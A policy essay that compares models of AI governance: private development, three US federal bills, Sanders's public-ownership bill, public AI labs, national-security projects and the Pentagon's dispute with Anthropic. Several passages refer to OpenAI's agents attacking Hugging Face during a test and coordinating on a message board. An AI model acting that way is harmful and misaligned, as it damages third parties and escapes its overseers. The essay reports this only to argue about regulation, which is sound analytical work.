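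One reader asked whether the model amounted to letting companies do as they like. Bostrom said it did not, because both the company and the host government could refuse to deploy a dangerous system. He accepted that the model does not specifically address an AI that tries to take over on its own initiative, but said that every alternative has the same problem. The model also offers nothing to people who want to stop AGI altogether. Bostrom thinks AI is more likely to be aligned (roughly, to act as people intend) than to be shut down.

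Another objection concerned China, where investors have weaker legal protection and the Communist Party can interfere in companies. Bostrom replied that a Chinese company would count as an example of his model only if foreign investors could rely on their rights. He argued that this makes the model less likely in China but no less desirable there. But this condition means that the model, which he calls geographically neutral, would work only in countries with strong courts and some restraint on the state.

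Another criticism was that Bostrom defines the model too broadly. He counts low public spending and the consent of AI companies among its advantages, but he also says it is compatible with strict regulation and even a public-private partnership. Bostrom replied that governments could choose how much to spend, and that companies would still prefer public investment to nationalisation. He is probably right, but the more tightly a government controls the companies, the less willingly they and their investors will cooperate. That weakens one of the model's main attractions, which was that it would be easy to adopt.

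### The market-liberal case

Free-market think tanks such as the R Street Institute, the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute are sceptical of state ownership in general, for reasons that do not depend on Bostrom's international design. Adam Thierer of R Street has long argued for "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try new technologies without first asking an official. The idea owes much to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who described competition as a way of discovering things that nobody knows in advance. Officials could not have known ten years ago which AI designs or products would succeed. Companies tried many of them, and investors bore the losses from those that failed. Anthropic exists because several OpenAI employees disagreed with their employer and could raise money to start their own company, which they could not have done under a single government project.

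However, markets mainly discover what customers will pay for. OpenAI's prices, for instance, did not have to reflect the risk its hacking test posed to Hugging Face. The discovery argument is a good reason to have several developers, but it doesn't show that they will take enough care with other people's safety.

Market liberals also object that state ownership leads to cronyism. A government that owns part of a company has a reason to favour it with contracts and lenient rules, and the company has a reason to please the government. After the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, Scott Lincicome of Cato warned that politics would increasingly drive Intel's decisions. By this reasoning, Bostrom's single company would be little better than a nationalised one, since the state would choose one company and hold back the others.

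Private companies can also shape the rules in their favour. Anthropic circulated a draft federal AI bill to lawmakers in 2026. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Market liberals usually conclude from such cases that governments should write fewer rules, but someone more worried about AI could just as well conclude that companies should have less influence over the rules.

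Market liberals also worry about political control of what AI tells people. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, warned in 2025 of an "Orwellian" AI that distorts its answers to suit those in power. A government that ran the main chatbot could change its answers after every election. Private owners can slant answers too, as the complaint about Grok suggests, but a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor. This protection weakens as the number of real alternatives falls, and a monopoly would remove it.

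### Three federal bills

The case for private development depends on the quality of the public rules, and in the United States most of those rules are still proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three serious bills, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

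| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who may block a model | The government | The government, by refusing the approval each advanced model needs before release | The Commerce Secretary, by refusing release or by emergency order |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
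| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Approval required before release | Binding standards set by the government |
| New liability for harm | None reported | None reported | Developers, for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | Maloy |

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with four other members, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan released a revised version in November without Obernolte. It adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor.

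The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Trahan's office, describes the emergency procedure in the July version. A developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Breaking the rules would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. No federal official other than the Commerce Secretary could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Nobody clearly held that power when officials intervened over Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026, and such a clause would have settled who did.

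Independent verifiers appeal to people who distrust both companies and regulators. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that verifiers should compete and answer for real-world outcomes. But a verifier that depends on a developer for business has a reason to be lenient, so much depends on who chooses and pays it. Schiff had called in September for a law requiring AI companies to admit "truly independent monitors" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

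A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wants binding safety standards in addition to outside checks, and it wants the government rather than AI companies to write them. It made this request in a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the demand, but the SAFE AI Act does. It would also go further by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, limit how fast a company's models may grow in capability and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

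The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much these differences could matter. OpenAI's agents attacked during a test, before any release, so a rule that required approval only at release would have applied too late. The SAFE AI Act would require evaluators to test models before a company used them, even internally. That might not have been enough either, since the attack began during an evaluation. But officials inside OpenAI might have noticed the agents' message board during the days the agents were using it. The liability rule would also have given Hugging Face a clearer claim against OpenAI, which it could have pursued without waiting for a state attorney general to act.

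Maloy says the bill (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) would give companies "clear rules" and bring in outsiders to check their work. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to fall behind if AI advances very quickly, and suggests that officials meet company leaders regularly or work inside the companies. Without waiting for Congress, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

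## The case for public ownership

None of the three federal bills would change who owns the AI companies. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to own half of them, so that it receives half of the gains and can block decisions that harm it. Others propose a small public shareholding, or want the government to build its own AI and leave the companies alone.

### Humanity's collective work

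Companies trained their models on books, journalism, computer code and conversations produced by vast numbers of people, mostly without asking or paying them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders concludes that the wealth AI generates "must benefit humanity". Few people deny that the models depend on this material, but that alone does not establish a right to own the companies. Sanders combines two arguments for this right, one about theft and one about a shared resource.

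If the companies stole people's work, the usual remedy is to compensate the people who made it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on books could be lawful, so the company paid only for the piracy. Someone who once answered a question on a web forum will never collect anything this way, because making the claim would cost more than it was worth. A public fund could compensate such people as a group, but it would pay all Americans equally, including those who contributed nothing, and would exclude even foreigners who contributed a lot.

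Sanders makes a resource argument, comparing AI to the oil that pays for public funds in Norway and Alaska. This argument does not require anyone to identify victims. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports an objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute that those governments already owned or controlled the oil. Knowledge also differs from oil because a company can train on an encyclopedia and leave it intact for everyone else.

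To support public ownership, the argument needs the premise that the public owns shared knowledge and may charge for its commercial use. That premise would apply to far more than AI. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 2000 that shared knowledge and institutions produce perhaps 90% of income in rich countries. He used this to defend a high flat tax on everyone's income, with part of the revenue paid back to everyone, which is very different from taking shares in one industry's companies.

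Even if the premise is right, it gives no reason to set the public's share at 50%. Engineers, chipmakers and investors also contributed to the models, and there is no agreed way to divide the credit. There is also no reason to favour Americans. A Brazilian journalist whose articles went into the training data has as good a claim as one in Ohio, so an international fund would fit the argument better than a national one.

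Inequality provides a separate argument for public ownership, which Patterson and Mallaby set out without fully endorsing in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The richest 1% of Americans own nearly a third of the country's wealth, and the bottom half own 2.5%. If AI makes capital more valuable and labour less so, owners of capital will gain what workers lose. A public shareholding would then work like insurance, paying most if AI companies took over much of people's work and little if AI fell short of expectations and people kept their jobs. This seems a stronger reason for public shares than the collective-work argument, although a tax on capital might serve the same purpose.

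### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It covers any company with gross receipts above $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic's revenue was running at almost $47 billion a year in May, more than 200 times that threshold. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, predicts that the tax would reach well beyond the leading developers.

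Each company would pay the tax by issuing new shares to the Treasury. To give the state a 50% stake, a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100, because issuing only 50 would give the state 50 out of 150, or a third. An investor with 10 of the original shares would then own 5% of the company instead of 10%. In general, a company with N shares must issue N × s/(1 − s) new ones to give the state a fraction s. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%, which in this example would mean issuing 150 new shares and would reduce the investor's stake to 4%.

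Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but companies would also have to give the Treasury a matching number of shares whenever they issued more, including to employees. If the company in the example sold 20 shares to raise money, it would owe the Treasury another 20. The investor's stake would fall from 5% to about 4.2%, compared with 4.5% without the matching rule. Fundraising would therefore cost existing shareholders more, and AI developers raise money often.

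The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, which matters most where founders have special voting stock. Anthropic's one Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes, and its one Class T share elects a majority of the board. Read literally, the bill would make Anthropic issue a second share of each class to the government. The government and the founders and trustees could then do little without each other's agreement, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie. The government would be stronger at a company with many independent shareholders, because it would need only a few of them to side with it.

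A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the state's votes. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's. Five seats would be for people with particular backgrounds: labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. Members would serve five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. At most four could belong to the same party. Critics doubt that these rules would keep the commission independent.

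The commission would also put its own directors on each company's board. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the financial interests of the company or its other shareholders, and nobody could sue them for doing so. A state director could, for example, vote to delay a profitable model by six months for more testing. This answers the complaint that market pressure overrides a company's mission. But the bill does not rank the five goals, which can conflict. A model that is safe and cheap to run might put a million people out of work, and a state director could cite the bill to vote for or against it.

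Companies that do more than AI would have 90 days to separate the AI business from the rest. The two parts could not own each other, share directors or run joint ventures. Google would have to split Gemini from its search engine, though it uses Gemini in search. Amazon could not both keep its stake in Anthropic and sell groceries. Sanders concedes that a public stake is "complicated" where AI is only part of a company's business. The 90-day deadline also looks far too short, since AT&T had about two years in the 1980s to split off its local telephone companies.

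Roll Call (2026) noted when Sanders published the text that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders could reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will control both houses, but it would still need Donald Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, bases its estimate of the fund's value on June 2026 share prices. Each year the fund would make 5% of its value available for direct payments and public services. That would be $350 billion, which Columbia Gorge News calculates is about $1,045 per US resident. Alaska's fund, which is financed by oil revenue, paid residents $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 each in 2025.

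The division is correct, but the bill does not specify where the cash would come from. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell its shares, which leaves dividends as the obvious source. Every share receives the same dividend, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to collect $350 billion. Large technology companies usually pay dividends worth less than 1% of their value, and many AI developers pay none. At 1%, the fund would collect $70 billion, or about $209 a person. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, which would leave no profit to share. To make up the difference, the government would have to borrow, raise other taxes or let the fund sell shares, which would reduce the fund's votes.

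The $7 trillion figure is also based on the companies' value before the law passed. Investors would probably value them less afterwards, since half of the votes would go to an owner with aims other than profit. If the companies lost 30% of their value, the fund would be worth $4.9 trillion and a 5% payout would come to about $730 a person.

Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would pay nothing for its shares, and the bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, so taxpayers would not lose invested money. But the public would own a 50% stake in the companies, so its fund would lose value if they did.

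Norway protects itself against such a fall by spreading its money widely. Its fund is worth well over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 for each citizen, and has holdings in thousands of companies around the world (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). The American fund would hold about $21,000 a person, all of it in one industry.

### OpenAI's 5% and Trump's "partnership"

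Sam Altman of OpenAI began pitching a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, more than a year before Sanders's bill. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and distribute the proceeds to citizens. The press reported in July that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake and wanted other developers to do the same. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the talks were very preliminary and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. A week later Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, 2026).

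A 5% stake would give the public much less than Sanders's bill. At OpenAI's reported November valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% of the company would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $187 for each American. If every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5%, a fund with the same payout rule would pay about $104 a person each year. Existing shareholders would lose little, since someone with 10% of a company would still have 9.5%.

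OpenAI had other reasons to make the offer. The administration had just pressed it to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models, and a government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money by delaying the company's products. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move". Mallaby suspects that Altman wanted to show investors, before OpenAI listed its shares, that the government would help it win contracts. Whatever the motive, part-ownership would create a conflict of interest, because the agency deciding whether to hold back a model would belong to a government that profits from its release.

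Trump likes the idea of public stakes, and said on 5 June that a partnership between the companies and the public "would be a beautiful thing". David Sacks, who had advised him on AI, had warned that morning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Vice President JD Vance says Trump prefers shares to cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware.

No deal has since been made public. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted in late August that the White House had released no details as of July. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). It had instead been exploring a "digital dividend", cash payments to Americans that would be funded by taxes on the AI industry.

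In the meantime, some owners plan to give shares or money to children through Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for young Americans. The government puts $1,000 into the accounts of children born between 2025 and 2028. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts* that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, will give one share to every active account and that Musk will match it with another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that an Anthropic founder also plans a large gift (Reuters, *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*, 2026). These gifts spread some wealth, but they go to individuals, so the state gains no stake in the companies or say in how they are run.

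### Money without votes

The US government's best-known recent shareholding is in the chipmaker Intel, of which it took 9.9% in August 2025 at $20.47 a share. The government paid $8.9 billion, according to IANS (2026), mostly with grants that Congress had approved under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chip factories. By July 2026 the share price had risen by nearly 400%, so the stake was worth more than $40 billion on paper.

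Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no seat on the board and must vote with the board on most matters. Fortune (2026) reports that the deal also removed clauses in an earlier $2.2 billion grant that let the government reclaim money or share in profits. The stake has brought informal influence, but mostly on Intel's behalf. Mallaby cites reporting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the heads of other technology companies and urged them to use Intel as a supplier. A pending lawsuit argues that only Congress can authorise such a shareholding.

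US Steel is the reverse case. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought it in 2025, the US government demanded a "golden share", which pays no dividends but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing plants. The table compares these cases with the AI proposals.

| Arrangement | Public's financial share | Public's power over the company | How the public obtains it |
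|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Half of the votes, and directors on the board | A compulsory tax paid in shares |
| OpenAI's reported idea | About 5% | No terms announced | A gift |
| Intel | 9.9% | Very little, since the state mostly votes with the board | An exchange for grants |
| US Steel | None | Veto over certain decisions | A condition of approving a merger |
| SpaceX gifts | Two shares for each account | Almost none | A gift to individual children |

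People who mainly want to share the gains have little need for voting shares. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, and a colleague have proposed a tax that companies would pay in stock without giving the state control, according to The Financial Express. An ordinary corporate tax already works somewhat like a non-voting share, since a 21% rate gives the Treasury about a fifth of taxable profits but no vote. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance, said "JUST. TAX. THEM." in response to OpenAI's offer.

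One advantage of stock over a profits tax is that it gives the public an immediate claim on a company's expected profits. A company can be worth a trillion dollars while it reports losses, and a profits tax collects nothing from it until the losses end. The company can also provide shares without needing cash. However, holding shares exposes the public to the risk that the profits never come.

A small stake without votes may be worse than none for people who want to correct the companies' decisions, because it gives the government a reason to want higher share prices but no new power to make the companies careful. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, makes this point about deals like Intel's. Sanders's bill does provide that power, but it also ties annual payments to the companies' market value. At the promised payout, a safety rule that cut the fund's value by a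 tenth would cost each American about $100 a year, and opponents would surely use that loss to argue against the rule.

### Taking over after a crash

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose a full public takeover of OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. They think investors may do so because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while competitors give similar ones away. Buying the companies after a collapse would cost taxpayers far less than buying them now.

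One plan would divide each AI company in two. Staff who design models and products would work in something like a national laboratory, with congressional oversight and civil-service pay. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities, with strict rules on what they could charge. The public developers would train only on properly licensed data, carry no paid promotion and limit training according to its public benefit. Competing companies would no longer each spend billions on near-identical models.

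The US government has taken over failing companies before. After the 2008 financial crisis it owned about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors, and it had sold both stakes by the end of 2013. Those were temporary rescues to protect jobs and the financial system, whereas Schneier and Sanders want the AI companies to stay publicly owned.

Investors have not abandoned the companies, as Anthropic's stock-market listing showed. If the government took them over after a crash, it would face a large bill even if the shares cost nothing. OpenAI's reported commitments to chips and data centres alone are more than three times the $200 billion a year that Congress spends on all research and development. Bankruptcy might free a public owner from some of those contracts, but the owner would then have fewer computers to run.

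The proposal also has an internal tension. If free models are only months behind and almost as good, the public would lose little when OpenAI and Anthropic disappeared, and the government could run those models at a fraction of the cost. If the two companies are too valuable to lose, their staff probably matter most, and many of them could earn much more elsewhere than on civil-service pay. Readers of Schneier's blog objected more simply that another company would buy what remained of the two firms.

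### A public option

A government can build its own AI without seizing private property. Schneier and Sanders cite public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as evidence that this can work.

Switzerland's model, Apertus, came out in September 2025. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, the training method and the means to reconstruct the training data. The data excludes websites whose owners had opted out. Apertus therefore meets several of the demands that Schneier and Sanders make of a public model, and anyone may use or change it for free.

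Apertus performed about as well as other fully open models of its time, but well behind the best commercial systems. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. With 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, Apertus would have needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the size at which Sanders's bill would count a model as an AI service. Switzerland has shown that a public body can build a competent and unusually transparent model with a national supercomputer, but not that one can keep up with the best commercial systems.

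The American Genesis Mission has a narrower purpose, which is to speed up scientific research. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy was to link the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories into one platform. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for early projects, and 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to take part. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure that year, roughly 1,300 times as much. Since private developers supply some of the models, the Genesis Mission is only partly a public option, and it does not offer the public a general-purpose assistant.

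Whether a public option needs to match the frontier depends on its purpose. A model that is a year behind can still translate documents, help with schoolwork or answer questions about benefits, and it would give people an alternative if private companies raised their prices or slanted their models' answers. It would do much less about the dangers that lead people to call for public control. A public laboratory in Lugano or Tennessee could not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. But it would employ people who had trained a large model, and a regulator could ask them whether a company's account of its own system was plausible.

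## The case for government direction on national security grounds

The national security argument for government direction starts from AI's uses in war, intelligence and cyber defence, whereas Sanders and Schneier want public ownership mainly so that citizens can share in AI and have a say in it. The security argument is that if advanced AI will matter as much in these fields as nuclear weapons did, the government has to direct its development, whoever owns the companies. Some who accept this call for a single national project, while others expect the government to gain control gradually, without buying the companies.

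### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. His main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He expects it soon after AGI, because AI systems could then take over AI research and make a decade's progress in a year. At that pace, he argues, a lead of a few months might decide a war.

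Aschenbrenner doubts that any company could be trusted with superintelligence. A chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. Democracies already control dangerous weapons by giving them to an elected government and restraining that government through courts, a legislature and officers who refuse illegal orders. These restraints have lasted for centuries. He contrasts them with the special governance structures of AI companies, which "collapsed the first time they were tested", an apparent reference to OpenAI's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman.

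He also thinks a company cannot keep its work from China. If Chinese intelligence made stealing model weights its first priority, the developer would need strictly vetted staff under constant monitoring, secure rooms to work in and guarded data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer already. If so, the companies need a lot of help from the intelligence agencies, but the government could provide it without choosing what they train. Private defence contractors handle secret work under government security rules, and Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance in this way. A clearance for classified projects does not protect a company's commercial models, but the government could extend similar rules to them.

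Aschenbrenner's argument about speed is harder to answer with regulation. Suppose the tests of a new model give ambiguous results, and a delay of three months would let researchers find out whether it is safe. In the same week, intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current weights and is racing ahead with them. Somebody has to decide within days whether to wait. A regulator that takes years to write safety standards would be too slow, and company managers might not even have clearance to read the reports. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would handle the dilemma well, only that it would do better than a start-up. His case for a project rather than security rules also depends heavily on how suddenly superintelligence arrives, since he accepts that regulation may be enough if AI develops more slowly.

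Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI developers, rather than nationalisation in the strict sense. The companies would work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon. The developers would "voluntarily" merge, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. The Senate might confirm the project's leaders. Companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing did when it used technology from its air force bombers in the 707 airliner.

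He says his main claim is a forecast, not a recommendation. The forecast could be right even if the project were a bad idea, for instance because it provoked other countries into racing.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended on 19 November 2024 that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, this was the first of 32 recommendations. The commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive domain.

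The commission said much less about how the programme would work. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the government would have to use contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left this to the executive branch. The programme he described sounds more like very large-scale procurement than a state laboratory.

The original Manhattan Project combined government control with private work. The US Army ran it from 1942, at a total cost of about $2 billion, and it employed around 130,000 people at its peak. Private companies did much of the work. Du Pont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the plants and everything they produced. Companies still make parts for American nuclear weapons, though none may possess a finished one.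 Most of the workers and almost everyone in Congress did not know what the project was building, but Soviet spies learned a great deal about it.

The government was also slow to begin. Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for research, and the full effort did not start until December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be just as late and clumsy with AI.

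The analogy with the Manhattan Project is weakest on funding. At its peak the project cost 0.4% of US output in a year, which The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts at about $100 billion today. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about four times that on AI infrastructure in 2025. The physicists of 1941 needed the government because nobody else would pay for an atomic bomb, whereas AI developers already have investors and paying customers. A government that withdrew their best models from sale would have to replace that revenue.

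The bomb also had a single use and a single buyer. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that AGI may be more like "intelligence on tap", an input that many industries combine with their own tools and knowledge to make thousands of products. A government can keep a weapon secret without controlling everything that went into it, as governments have done with most military technology. The air force keeps the design of its stealth aircraft secret, for instance, but anyone can buy aluminium. On this view, the Pentagon could classify a targeting system built on Claude and leave Claude itself on sale.

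Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison for a similar reason. He says he recommends Nvidia's chips to his family but would not recommend atomic bombs to them. Huang has a business to protect, and his joke does not address Aschenbrenner's main point, which concerns AI far more capable than today's. If one general system could design weapons, break into networks and plan campaigns by itself, it would be as dangerous as a finished weapon. The analogy would then be much stronger as a reason for control, but it would still be little help in deciding how to take over an industry with more than a billion customers.

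### Soft nationalisation

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in 2024 that the government was unlikely to build anything like the Project. The industry had more than $1 trillion of private funding, and the AI work of companies such as Google and Microsoft was closely tied to the rest of their business. Politicians would also fear that a takeover might make the United States lose its lead. Cheng and Katzke expected what they called soft nationalisation, in which the government would add one control after another as its security worries grew and take full ownership only as a last resort.

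The controls, or levers, can be arranged roughly from the mildest to the strongest:

1. Reporting. Developers tell the government about large training runs, computing clusters and the results of safety tests. President Biden imposed such a duty in 2023 using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.
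2. Testing. Government experts examine a model, ideally before its release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this under voluntary agreements with developers.
3. Security rules. The government decides how companies must guard their weights and which employees may work with them. It might even restrict where researchers can travel or take their next job.
4. Procurement. The government buys AI only on conditions it chooses. A company may refuse, but refusing becomes expensive once it depends on the contracts.
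5. Priority orders. The Defense Production Act also lets the government put its own orders ahead of those of a company's other customers. The company cannot simply decline.
6. Release approval. A company has to wait for an official's consent before it offers a model to the public.

This forecast can hardly be wrong if every new rule counts as soft nationalisation, because it then amounts to a prediction that the government will regulate AI. Airlines and drug companies report to the government, submit to tests and follow safety rules, but few people would say the state has nationalised them. A better test is whether officials have begun to make decisions that the owners would have made differently.

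The Cairo Review names four developments that could lead Washington to use the stronger measures. A model could cross an obvious danger threshold, officials could learn of a major advance too late, the armed forces could come to depend on private models, or China could achieve a breakthrough. Military dependence on private models led to the first big confrontation.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

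Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how these two prohibitions led to a constitutional dispute.

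In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Congress had not written the surveillance laws with AI in mind. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

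Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would treat it as a danger to national security, declaring it a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the government. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with up to six months for those that needed time to replace it. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on two laws meant to keep saboteurs out of government systems. But on 4 March the Pentagon's lead negotiator emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

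Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company may refuse to work for the armed forces, but can't build its product into military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove the people who command the armed forces, but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal court.

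Anthropic's restrictions were weaker than a "veto", however, because they were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The Pentagon could also buy from someone else, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract still gave Anthropic some leverage, since a department that broke its promises might lose access to later models. The underlying disagreement was about who should set limits where the law has not caught up with the technology. Congress could settle that by passing a law on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

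The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She struck down the designation under one of the two laws and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She said the Pentagon remained free to choose its own AI supplier.

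Anthropic had to challenge the other designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend it while the case continued. The court's order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), concerned a law on federal purchasing. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against court interference in the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

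At the hearing in May, two of the three judges focused on AI's unpredictability. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They ruled for the government on 25 September. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that a heavily restricted model would shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted a month earlier.

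Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but other agencies may use it and military contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic.

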